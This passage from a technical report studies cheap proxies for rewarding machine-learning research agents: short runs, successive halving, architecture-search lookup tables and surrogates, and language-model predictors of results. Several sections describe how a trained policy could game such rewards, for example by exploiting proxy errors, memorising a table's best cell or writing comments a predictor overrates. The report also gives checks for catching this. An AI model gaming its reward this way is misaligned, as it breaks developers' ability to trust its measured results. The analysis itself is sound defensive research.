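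where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. If a proxy run costs a tenth of a full run, the same budget buys 100 proxy runs or 10 full runs. Since $m_{100}$ is 2.51 and $m_{10}$ is 1.54, the proxy runs win only if $r$ exceeds 1.54/2.51, or about 0.61. For normal scores, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.60, or to putting 71% of pairs in the right order.

Making proxies cheaper lowers the break-even correlation only modestly, because the maximum grows slowly with $n$. At a hundredth of the cost, the developer could test 1,000 ideas, but the break-even correlation would fall only to 0.47.

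The developer can usually do better by splitting the budget. The table shows the approximate expected gain when full runs have no noise.

| Use of the budget | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 full runs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 proxy runs | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50 proxy runs, then full runs of the best 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With the split, even a weak proxy is useful, because it only has to get a good idea into the top five.

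This arithmetic applies to choosing one idea. In reinforcement learning, it also matters why the correlation is imperfect. Random noise largely averages out over thousands of episodes, but the policy learns systematic errors, such as a bias toward small models.

### When the policy leaves the measured range

A correlation measured on one sample of ideas may not hold after training, because training changes which ideas the policy proposes. Narrowing the range of proxy scores is enough to lower it. A correlation of 0.8 across all ideas falls to about 0.48 among the top tenth by proxy score, because those ideas differ little on the proxy. The same proxy therefore gives a much less reliable reward to a policy that has learned to propose only such ideas.

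The relation between small-run and full-run results can also change. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, learning rates above 0.000005 could look good on the small model but make the large one overfit. A policy trained on the small model's results could be rewarded for raising the rate further, and a check on five random settings would be unlikely to reveal this. The break-even calculation does not cover ideas outside the sample.

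### Successive halving

A developer does not have to choose a single length for the proxy. *Successive halving* starts many short runs and continues only the best, usually the top half or quarter at each stage. With 64 ideas, it could go like this:

1. Train all 64 for 15 minutes, which takes 16 machine-hours, and keep the best 16.
2. Continue those 16 to one hour, which takes another 12, and keep the best 4.
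3. Continue those 4 to four hours, which takes another 12, and pick the winner.

The total is 40 machine-hours, compared with 256 for training every idea for four hours. However, the first cut can drop ideas that start slowly but do better later. In the earlier example of a fixed time limit, idea B overtakes idea A after 30 minutes. At the 15-minute cut, A still leads with a loss of 3.37 against 3.47, so B is dropped if 16 other ideas start like A.

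Hyperband, a widely used scheduler, reduces this risk by running several such tournaments with first stages of different lengths. ASHA, a version for many parallel workers, promotes a run as soon as it is among the best so far, so workers don't wait for a stage to finish. Learning rates complicate both methods. Most training programs lower the rate toward the planned end, so a run paused halfway looks worse than one planned for that length. Restarting the survivors with a new schedule avoids this but raises the total in the example to 48 machine-hours.

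When a search wrongly cuts an idea, it loses only that idea. If the stage an idea reaches also sets its reward, cutting B early gives the policy a negative advantage for proposing it, and the policy then proposes fewer ideas that, like B, start slowly.

In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) compared 12 training recipes in stages lasting from 5 minutes to 12 hours, using a single-GPU program derived from Karpathy's autoresearch. After 5 minutes, the eventual winner ranked tenth on one machine and eighth on the other. Keeping only the half with the lowest average loss at that point would have eliminated both the winner and the runner-up. After 10 minutes, with repeated runs, the winner ranked fourth, and the recipe in first place went on to finish last of the three that ran for 12 hours.

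The winner advanced because the rules, fixed in advance, reserved places for two reference recipes regardless of their early scores. The 12-hour stage took 144 GPU-hours, while continuing all nine recipes from the repeated 10-minute stage would have taken 432. Because the other six recipes were not continued, it is unknown whether one of them would have won.

The 5-minute rankings from the two machines barely agreed, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.18, calculated from the published ranks. This is partly because the machines had different GPUs and so got through different amounts of training in five minutes. But a measurement that changes this much with the hardware can't be a reliable guide to a 12-hour run.

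The winner was also the largest of the three finalists, with 50 million parameters compared with 33 million for the early leader. In a two-minute test, it processed 20 million tokens while a much smaller model processed 82 million. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) found the same tendency in 613 earlier experiments, where the penalties for deeper models, wider models and larger batches were greatest in the shortest runs. Short runs are therefore predictably biased against larger models and batches. The comparison across stages is imperfect, though, because each new stage also used different random seeds.

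### Autoresearch on a larger model

The best-known success is autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made a small model train faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

According to the nanochat notes, the agent worked on a model of depth 12, and its changes carried over to depth 24, where the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five identical runs averaged a CORE score of 0.269, above the required 0.2565. Karpathy used a private version of the program, so its time limit may have differed from the public version's five minutes.

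This shows that the changes helped together, but not that each of the 20 helped or that the small model ranked them correctly. There is also no record of whether any rejected changes would have worked at depth 24. One of nanochat's own settings did fail to transfer. Karpathy had tuned the batch size to about 0.5 million tokens at depth 12, but a model of depth 26 did better with 1 million. Correcting the batch size cut the record time from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, and Karpathy then wrote a rule that calculates it from the depth.

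*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* provides no evidence on whether small runs rank ideas as full runs do. It does not test whether its best ideas also help larger models or work on other datasets, and it lists this first among its limitations.

### Why small models mislead

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that much of the trouble in predicting large runs from small ones comes from poor tuning. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of models up to 268 million. With 4 sets of hyperparameters per size, they found no regular relation between size and loss. With 64 sets they could see a pattern, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions.

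Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting, a developer would need 37 random tries on the smaller model and 10 on the larger. The 37 tries still take far less compute than a single run of the larger model. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, one run at 134 million parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 4 million.

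This is a serious problem for an agent's reward because an automated executor typically tests each idea once, with whatever settings the agent chose. On a small model, a good idea with an unsuitable learning rate can easily lose to a mediocre idea whose learning rate happens to suit it. Giving each idea a few dozen tiny runs may rank ideas better than giving each one larger run with the same total compute.

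As a test, Lourie and colleagues used small runs to revisit a question that researchers had worked on for nearly three years: whether a transformer should normalise its signals before or after each layer's main computation. The results favoured normalising before, which is today's standard answer, and the roughly 1,500 runs used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. But the team knew the answer in advance, and the extrapolation was ambiguous. When they let the two designs approach different final losses, normalising after appeared to be better at sizes far beyond those tested. They therefore advise against choosing a design on its extrapolated loss alone, and give more weight to which one does better near the measured sizes and is easier to tune.

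Their method covers changes to the model, not to its training data. With fixed data, two models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but this no longer holds when the data change. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examined data recipes in more than 20,000 training runs. When small models were trained at their usual learning rates, their rankings of the recipes had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the large model's. That may exceed the break-even point of 0.60, but choosing only the top few recipes this way could still raise the large model's validation loss by more than 0.25. Training the small models with much lower learning rates improved the rankings on nearly every measure.

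### A ten-week case study

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image classifier over ten weeks. The agent submitted about 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It changed one thing at a time and kept a change if accuracy rose. It began with small models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, then moved to larger models on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and finally to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

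Three findings reversed at the first move:

| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training images (mixup) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Soften the target labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stop skipping random layers in training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The agent carried its old settings over and re-examined them only after a person told it to retune. Model size, dataset and parts of the training procedure changed at the same time, so the reversals can't be attributed to size alone.

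On ImageNet, the agent kept only 2 of 18 changes. Accuracy after 100 passes through the data rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the model grew from 22 to 27 million parameters. The team trained the starting design for the full 300 passes, which brought it to 79.00%, but didn't do the same for the improved design, so the study doesn't show which is better at full length. The extra training added 1.35 points, about five times the agent's improvement.

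### Keeping a proxy honest

None of these studies tests a complete schedule of checks for a proxy used as a reward, so the numbers here are rules of thumb. Suppose the budget is 10,000 GPU-hours, a full run takes 10 and a proxy run takes 1. A developer could hold back a tenth of the budget, enough for 100 full runs, and proceed as follows:

1. Before training, draw 30 working ideas from the policy, spread across the range of proxy scores, and run them at full size. If the rank correlation is below about 0.6, lengthen the proxy or tune each idea more before relying on it alone.
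2. Repeat one or two full runs with new seeds, to learn how large a difference has to be before it means anything.
3. Keep the other full runs for about seven later checks of ten ideas each, drawn at random from what the policy currently proposes. A check is due whenever the average proxy score has risen by half the original standard deviation.
4. Recalibrate at once if the model size, dataset, time limit or type of GPU changes. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the conditions under which each finding held, and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

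Ten runs are too few to estimate a new correlation, but they can expose a large failure. If $r$ was 0.7 and the average proxy score has risen by two standard deviations, full-scale results should have risen by about 1.4. The average of ten ideas has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{10}} \approx 0.23$$

An average rise of only 0.5 would be four standard errors too low. A small shortfall would be weaker evidence, because the estimate of $r$ from the first 30 pairs is itself uncertain.

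The policy is most clearly exploiting the proxy when the proxy score keeps rising while full-scale results stay flat. The developer can often catch this earlier, and for less money, by running the current best ideas for twice the usual proxy time. If their lead over the baseline shrinks, the lead probably came from the time limit. It is also suspicious if most of the winning ideas share a trick that suits short runs, such as shrinking the model so that it trains on more data in five minutes. If the loss is suddenly and implausibly low, the developer should read the code before paying for a full run, because a leak of the answers into the model's input would produce equally good results at full size.

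## Looking results up: tables and fitted predictors from neural architecture search

A developer can also avoid running an experiment by looking up its result. Researchers developed this approach in neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. The field began with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and each reward required training a network.

### A trained network for every reward

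Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to design image classifiers for CIFAR-10. The controller writes a design as a string of tokens, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. A worker trains the resulting network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The reward is the cube of the network's best validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing gives more weight to gains at high accuracy, so going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.025 to the reward, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.008. The controller learns by policy gradient, with a moving average of earlier accuracies as the baseline.

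The system trained 800 networks at a time, each on its own GPU, and 12,800 in all. The controller started from random weights, so everything it learned about network design came from these rewards. At first it designed networks of six layers, and the limit rose by two layers after every 1,600 networks. The early rewards therefore probably took less compute.

Later accounts disagree about how long the search took. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, but *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days. The longer figure is more credible because Zoph and Le both co-wrote the 2017 paper. It implies 537,600 GPU-hours, or 42 per network. That is about 18 times the ceiling for the nanoGPT run, although the GPUs were much slower than today's.

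The controller's best design had a test error of 4.47%. After the search, Zoph and Le added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%, just below the 3.74% of a leading human design.

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation in their follow-up by searching only for a small building block, or *cell*. They found good cells on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of them into larger networks for ImageNet. The best of these, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about 1.2 percentage points above the best published result and level with the best unpublished one. On CIFAR-10, the best network found by reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best found by random search.

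*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) made the next, much larger saving with ENAS, which uses *weight sharing*. ENAS trains one big network that contains every candidate as a part, and scores each candidate with the shared weights instead of training it separately. GDAS, the method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), was faster still.

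| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 537,600 |
| NASNet | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 48,000 |
| ENAS | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | under 16 |
| GDAS | 1 GPU for under 4 hours | under 4 |

### A table of every result

By 2019 there were many search methods, but few groups had the compute to compare them. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) therefore trained every network in a small search space and published the results as a *tabular benchmark*, so that researchers can look up a network's results instead of training it.

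To keep the space finite, Ying and colleagues fixed the outer structure of the network and varied only the cell. A cell is a graph of at most seven nodes, including its input and output, with at most nine connections. Each inner node performs a large convolution, a small convolution or max-pooling. There are $2^{21} \times 3^5$, or about 510 million, ways to write down such a cell, but many are invalid and many others are different descriptions of the same computation. To remove duplicates, they used a hashing procedure that gives equivalent graphs the same code, which left about 423,000 distinct cells.

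They trained each cell for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length, for a total of twelve runs per cell and over 5 million runs overall. Each run lowers its learning rate to zero by its last epoch, so the short results don't come from long runs stopped partway.

A researcher specifies a cell and a training length, and the table returns one of the three stored results at random to imitate the noise of a real run. The table also stores training times, so a researcher can count the time a search's experiments would have taken. Building the table took over 100 TPU-years (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), but a query takes milliseconds.

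*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers a smaller space of 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct, and records their accuracy and loss after every epoch on three image datasets. According to *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020), training one cell takes about 0.7, 1.4 and 4 GPU-hours on the three datasets. Training every cell once on all three would therefore take about 95,000 GPU-hours. The builders trained equivalent cells separately, so more than half of that time went to duplicates.

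### How many queries repay the cost

A table pays for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{table}}}{c_{\text{run}} - c_{\text{query}}}$$

queries, where $C_{\text{table}}$ is the cost of building it and the other two terms are the costs of a real run and a lookup. For NAS-Bench-101, Ying and colleagues equate 50,000 TPU-seconds with about 25 full-length runs, or 2,000 seconds each. A hundred TPU-years is 3.15 billion seconds, and a lookup costs almost nothing, so the table repays its cost after about 1.6 million queries.

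Ying and colleagues exceeded that number in their own paper. They ran each search method 500 times. Each run lasted up to 10 million simulated seconds and covered up to 5,000 networks, for a total of up to 2.5 million networks per method. Without the table, their comparison would have taken over 900 TPU-years.

Building a table is not worthwhile for someone who wants only one good network, since a single search of 5,000 networks takes about a three-hundredth of the compute. For training an agent, whether a table saves compute depends on the number of experiments per episode. With one experiment per episode, a run as long as the one on AppWorld (259,200 episodes) would make a sixth of the queries needed for the table to save compute, and with twenty it would make more than three times the number needed.

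A developer working alone can do better with a cache than with a full table. The cache runs an experiment the first time the policy proposes it and stores the result, so it takes less compute than the table as long as the policy doesn't try every experiment in the search space. A full table makes more sense when many groups will share it, or when someone needs to know how close a search came to the true best result.

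Because queries took little compute, each method could also be run 500 times, which showed how unreliable a single search is. The final distance from the best network varied roughly tenfold between repeats of the same method. A simplified form of reinforcement learning, which learned a separate probability for each connection and operation, overtook random search about as early as the best methods did but then approached the optimum much more slowly. A controller like NASNet's, with no extra tuning, quickly settled on designs far from the best.

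Hyperband gained less than usual from its short runs. Among the top tenth of cells, the rank correlation between accuracy after 36 epochs and after 108 epochs was only 0.365. This is an example of a proxy becoming less reliable once a policy proposes only good candidates.

### Fitting a model to a sample of runs

Training every network is possible only in small search spaces. The space used by DARTS, a popular weight-sharing method, has more than $10^{18}$ networks. To cover this space, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, trained about 60,000 of the networks and fitted a *surrogate*, a model that estimates the results of untrained networks.

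The sample had to cover the space broadly and include the regions where search methods end up. Random search supplied 23,746 networks, and nine other search methods supplied about 26,000 more. The team added about 1,000 from regions known to be poor and about 10,000 from separate analyses.

They compared several kinds of regression model on networks held out from training. The three best were LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and a graph neural network, which processes the network design as a graph. Their Kendall rank correlations with the measured accuracies were 0.82, 0.82 and 0.78, ignoring accuracy differences below 0.1 percentage points. To reproduce the noise of real training, the team fitted ten copies of each model and drew each answer from the spread of the copies' predictions.

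Even if a surrogate is accurate on held-out networks, a search that uses it may not behave as it would on the real task. Zela and colleagues therefore ran the same search methods on the real task and on the surrogates, and compared how quickly each improved. The final ranking of the methods was about the same on both. A single real run took up to 115 GPU-days, so they had only one per method for comparison.

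They then built a second surrogate for a space of about $10^{21}$ networks, using a random sample of 25,000 of them. It too reproduced the main differences between search methods.

### Why a fitted model can be more accurate than the table

Each table entry is a noisy estimate based only on that network's own runs. A surrogate's estimate is also based on results from similar networks, which tend to have similar accuracies, so some of the noise averages out.

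Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101. They fitted a graph neural network to one run per cell and predicted the average of the other two. Its mean error was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for looking up the first run. Its rank correlation was also higher, at 0.87 against 0.83. The network was better than the lookup even when trained on about 21,500 cells, or 5% of the space. Running those cells once at full length would take about 1.4 TPU-years, compared with 27 for every cell in the space.

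The comparison is with a table that has one run per cell, but the real table has three. The published squared errors allow a rough comparison with the full table. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run and $e$ the surrogate's typical error. The average of the two other runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$, so

$$\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 = 5.4 \times 10^{-5} \qquad\qquad e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 = 3.0 \times 10^{-5}$$

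for the lookup and the surrogate. This gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.60 percentage points and an $e$ of about 0.35. Averaging three runs also gives an error of $0.60/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.35. A surrogate fitted to one run of every cell was therefore about as accurate as the full table, and with more runs per cell the table would win.

The advantage also depends on the model. In the DARTS space, the graph neural network and LightGBM were more accurate than a single run, but XGBoost was less accurate.

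### Errors a policy can learn

The noise in a table is fixed, whereas real experiments have new noise each time, which largely averages out over many episodes. If a mediocre cell was lucky in its three runs, every query to the table returns one of those lucky results, and a policy can learn to propose that cell. This matters most among the most accurate cells, where differences are small. In NAS-Bench-101, eleven other cells have accuracies within two standard errors of the best one.

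A policy can also memorise the answer. Identifying one cell among 423,000 takes fewer than 19 bits, which is little information even for reinforcement learning. An agent that trains on one table for long enough may learn which cell scores best without learning how to search.

The main danger with a surrogate is poor predictions in regions where it had no training data. Zela and colleagues tested for this by leaving out all the networks found by one search method, refitting the surrogate, and predicting the accuracy of the omitted networks. When they left out the DARTS networks, the two tree-based models predicted accuracy worse than a constant guess at the average. DARTS often produces networks full of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. These networks perform badly, and the surrogates overestimated their accuracy. The rank correlation stayed close to 0.78, so a policy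 would still learn which of these networks were worse, but it would receive too much reward for all of them.

In contrast, when BANANAS was left out, the estimates were close but the rank correlation fell to between 0.57 and 0.60. This is because BANANAS finds mostly good networks, which are hard to tell apart.

A surrogate also needs to be fitted to failures. When Zela and colleagues fitted one only to networks with over 92% accuracy, it overestimated the worse networks and ranked them poorly, with a correlation of 0.29. A reward model fitted only to successful experiments would have the same problem, and it would have to score the many failures that an untrained agent produces.

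The most direct test of exploitation was in the larger space, where the team took the successive best networks from an evolutionary search on the surrogate and trained them for real. The Spearman correlation between predicted and real errors was 0.895. The surrogate slightly underestimated the errors of some networks at the end of the search, where one would expect exploitation to show. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one search with 1,000 queries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may make hundreds of thousands of queries, and the study did not test such a policy.

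Zela and colleagues recommend that search methods use only the surrogate's predictions, not its internals. They also advise against testing a search method that contains the same kind of model as the surrogate, and suggest repeating tests on a version fitted only to random networks. For building a surrogate, one of their suggestions is to train the networks it rates highest and add the results to its data. A developer could do the same during an agent's training to correct the overestimates the policy finds.

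### What a fixed space leaves out

Ying and colleagues trained every network in NAS-Bench-101 with the same recipe, including the learning rate and batch size. They chose the recipe that worked best on average for 50 random cells. To check whether a shared recipe distorts the ranking, they used an earlier collection of very small networks, each trained with many recipes. The Spearman correlation between accuracy under the shared recipe and accuracy under each network's own best recipe was 0.92. A shared recipe may have little effect on the ranking, at least for small networks.

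The larger loss is that nobody can use the table to learn about training recipes, so an agent rewarded from it would practise choosing architectures, which is the less valuable skill. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites a study on CIFAR-10 in which better training methods and wider networks improved accuracy by 3%, while choosing the best architecture improved it by less than 1%.

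Weight-sharing methods gain little from a table because they search by training one large shared network, and results from separately trained networks can't replace that training. They can use the table only to look up the designs they finally choose. NAS-Bench-101 does not support these methods directly, so *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) identifies parts of that benchmark's search space where they work. A research agent that reads loss curves or inspects a half-trained model has a similar problem with any table that holds only final scores. Some later benchmarks listed in *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) predict whole learning curves, which would help an agent that reads loss curves.

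Researchers can also tune their methods to the benchmark. In NAS-Bench-101, even how a cell is encoded affects which method wins. TPE did no better than random search with the standard encoding, but with another encoding it beat two of the three methods that had done best. Lindauer and Hutter also note that, more than 300 papers after Zoph and Le, most of the field still tested on the same two datasets.

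They advise using tables and surrogates for work that needs many repetitions, then confirming the findings with a few real training runs. Zela and colleagues, for example, used surrogates to re-examine an earlier study's conclusion that local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring design, works badly in the DARTS space. Local search did badly at first on the surrogates but became one of the best methods when it ran ten times longer. They then did a long run with real training, which confirmed the reversal.

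### Agents that write code

Tables are still useful for testing search methods. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), for example, uses NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 to test Bayesian optimisation methods, which fit a statistical model to past results to choose the next experiment. The closest example for language-model agents is the work of Guo and colleagues, whose agent chose settings for language-model experiments and received the results of completed runs.

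This works because the agent picks from a list. The nanoGPT agent could change any part of a program, so there was no list of experiments to run in advance. An agent trained on lookups also gets no practice in writing the code, fixing a crash or noticing that a result is too good to be true. A developer could use a table to train the agent to choose the next experiment, and train the other skills on real runs. Training on many tables and testing on unseen ones would make memorised answers less useful.

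Caching results works only partly for arbitrary code. NAS-Bench-101 can detect equivalent cells because its graphs are tiny, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. A developer can still catch exact repeats by comparing the final settings and the edited code after removing comments and formatting. This would have saved some GPU time in the nanoGPT run, which ended with many versions of the same two ideas, but the amount depends on how many versions were identical rather than just similar. Reusing a stored result also provides no new measurement of the noise.

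A surrogate carries over better than a table because it does not need every candidate evaluated in advance. It does need a description of each experiment that it can compare with earlier ones. In the DARTS space, a few dozen choices describe a network completely. A code change has no such fixed description, which is one reason to use a language model as the predictor. The lessons about data should still apply: the predictor needs failures in its training data, refitting as the policy moves into new regions, and continued real runs of the candidates with the highest predictions.

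## Predicting results with language models instead of running the experiment

Unlike a surrogate, a language model can read almost any program and guess how well it will score. A guess takes far less compute than a training run but is often wrong. The harm from an error depends on how the developer uses the prediction.

The safest way to use a language model's predictions is to choose which of several candidates to run. A wrong prediction may waste a run or skip a better candidate, but every score still comes from a real experiment.

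A developer can also show the agent predicted output, such as an error message or a training log, and let the agent revise its program in response. One wrong prediction can then lead to other errors, because the agent may spend several turns fixing a bug that doesn't exist. Running the final program limits the effect of these errors.

Replacing the measured reward in training is the riskiest use of a predictor, because each update reinforces whatever the predictor overrates, and the policy learns to exploit the predictor's errors. If a predictor gave higher scores to programs whose comments mention a well-known technique, the policy could learn to write such comments regardless of what the code did. That habit would then be in the weights and affect later tasks.

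### Choosing which program to run

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two programs will score better. The test uses 18,438 pairs drawn from 895 working programs that agents wrote for 26 MLE-bench tasks. The model is given the task description, both programs and a report on the data, and it predicts which program will score better, with a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-5.1 produces the report by writing a script that computes statistics, such as how common each class is, and then describing the script's output in words.

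DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. The validation scores from actually running the programs agree with the order on the hidden test set in only 72.2% of pairs. DeepSeek's predictions therefore gave about half the advantage over guessing that a real run gives.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek got 76.4% of pairs right on matching phrases from patents but only 38.7% on predicting forest types, which is below the 50% expected by chance. It was also weaker on longer lists, finding the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

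Zheng and colleagues then added the predictor to AIDE. At each improvement step, their agent writes ten candidates, compares them in pairs with a confidence gate of 0.7, and runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks with a limit of 12 hours, the agent reached its peak about six times as fast as AIDE. It outranked 73.9% of human contestants on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. About four-fifths of that gain came from one task, finding cacti in aerial photographs. When the agent ran the top two candidates instead of one, the average fell to 64.2%. The team attributes the drop to noisy validation scores, but with three runs per task, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

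The share of attempted improvements to a program that helped on the hidden test set is more informative. It was 30% with AIDE and 53% with the predictor.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

To decide whether an idea is worth its cost, a developer needs a prediction of how much it will change the score, as well as how it ranks against other ideas. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and implement 288 ideas on eight MLE-bench tasks. They asked for ideas that would improve the score in half the cases, and for plausible ideas that would lower it in the other half. Five models then predicted the new score from the current program, its score, the idea and the code change. The team measured each score change in units of the standard deviation of score changes on that task.

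| Predictor | $R^2$ | Slope of predicted on real change | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and real changes, so the correlation for Opus 5.5 is 0.70. By the earlier formula for choosing with a proxy, the idea Opus ranks best out of 100 would have an expected gain of 0.70 × 2.51, or about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten real runs. The correlation would probably be lower for an agent that proposes only ideas it believes in, because the ideas tested here included some that were meant to do harm, which widened the range of outcomes.

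All the slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. That is true, but any uncertain forecaster should predict smaller changes than the largest ones that occur. A developer who has a prediction and wants to know what to expect needs the slope of real changes on predicted ones. The two slopes multiply to $R^2$, so for Opus 5.5 it is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

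When Opus predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other models, the average is between 0.62 and 0.72. The predicted improvements are therefore somewhat too large, and a developer should scale them down before deciding whether a run is worth its cost.

Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for experiments on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 and 0.43 for the two image tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks. More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, and the team found no sign that models favour their own ideas. They conclude that predictions can help decide which ideas to run first but can't yet replace the runs. They ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent prediction error is noise in the experiments.

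A language model can accurately predict the result of an unsound idea. On the task about requests for free pizza, one idea was to add a column that records whether the giver's username is known. A known giver suggests that somebody gave the pizza, so the column probably leaks the answer. Opus predicted a rise of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real rise was 2.75.

### Imagined output for debugging

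In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a program's terminal output without running it, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. They ran AIDE with five language models on 17 MLE-bench tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 497,056 of the resulting programs, of which about 52% had crashed and 7% had timed out. The model's input is the program, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit. Its first output token indicates the type of error, or that there is no error, and the probability of that token is used as the model's confidence.

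On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, according to a judge model. The rate was 41.1% for the best prompted model and 28.0% for copying the output of the most similar training program. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases, but always guessing the typical score for the task achieves 55.2%.

MLE-World recognised every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It was worst at timeouts, predicting only 46% of them, because it has to estimate the run time from the size of the model and the data. Much of its skill is knowledge of particular tasks, since its accuracy fell to 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training. That was still higher than the best prompted model's 42.1%.

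In a search, the agent writes four candidate programs per step and uses MLE-World's predictions of their outputs to select, revise or combine them. Without the gate, it then runs the resulting program. With the gate, it runs the program only if confidence in the prediction is low or the predicted score would be a new best, and otherwise continues from the predicted output. It never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out, so a good program goes untested if that prediction is wrong.

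| After 12 hours | Average leaderboard percentile | Hours of real execution |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 45.4 | 9.9 |
| Five search methods with predictions | 47.1 to 52.1 | 7.8 to 8.9 |
| The same methods with the gate | 48.3 to 55.4 | 4.8 to 6.2 |

The gate saved 30% to 40% of the execution time with no clear loss of quality. To see how much confidence contributed, Ko and colleagues compared the gate with one that skipped half of the optional runs at random. After eight hours the two searches had almost the same percentile, 47.2 and 47.4, but the confidence gate had used 19% less execution time. Much of the saving therefore comes from skipping runs, regardless of how the gate chooses them.

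The comparison with AIDE leaves out the time spent producing the training data. The 202,000 successful programs alone would have taken about 6,500 hours if each ran for 115 seconds, the median for predicted successes in a separate sample. Each gated search saved about 4.4 hours compared with AIDE, so it would take roughly 1,500 searches to recover that time. The method suits a developer who already has a large store of old runs. AIDE might also have done better with access to those runs, but the team did not test this.

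### What a confidence gate saves and loses

Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 nanoGPT ideas, each taking 3.3 GPU-hours to test, and 200 of them would beat the baseline. The executor skips any idea that the predictor rejects with confidence above a threshold. The accuracies below are invented.

| | No gate | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs saved | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Rejections that are correct | – | 95% | 88% |
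| GPU-hours saved | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Good ideas lost | 0 | 15 | 72 |
| Good ideas found per 1,000 GPU-hours | 60 | 79 | 96 |

The lower threshold loses more than a third of the good ideas but finds 60% more good ideas for the same compute. A developer with an endless supply of similar ideas should prefer it, but the higher threshold is safer if good ideas are scarce.

In general, if the gate skips a share $s$ of all ideas, a share $a$ of its rejections is correct, and a share $g$ of all ideas is good, then the share of good ideas lost is

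$$\frac{s\,(1-a)}{g}$$

Skipping the same number of ideas at random would lose a share $s$ of the good ones, so the gate beats chance only if $1-a$ is smaller than $g$. If only 50 of the 1,000 ideas were good, a gate that rejected 300 with 95% accuracy would lose 15 of the 50, or 30%, the same share as random skipping. High accuracy is easy when nearly every idea fails, so a developer has to compare it with the failure rate.

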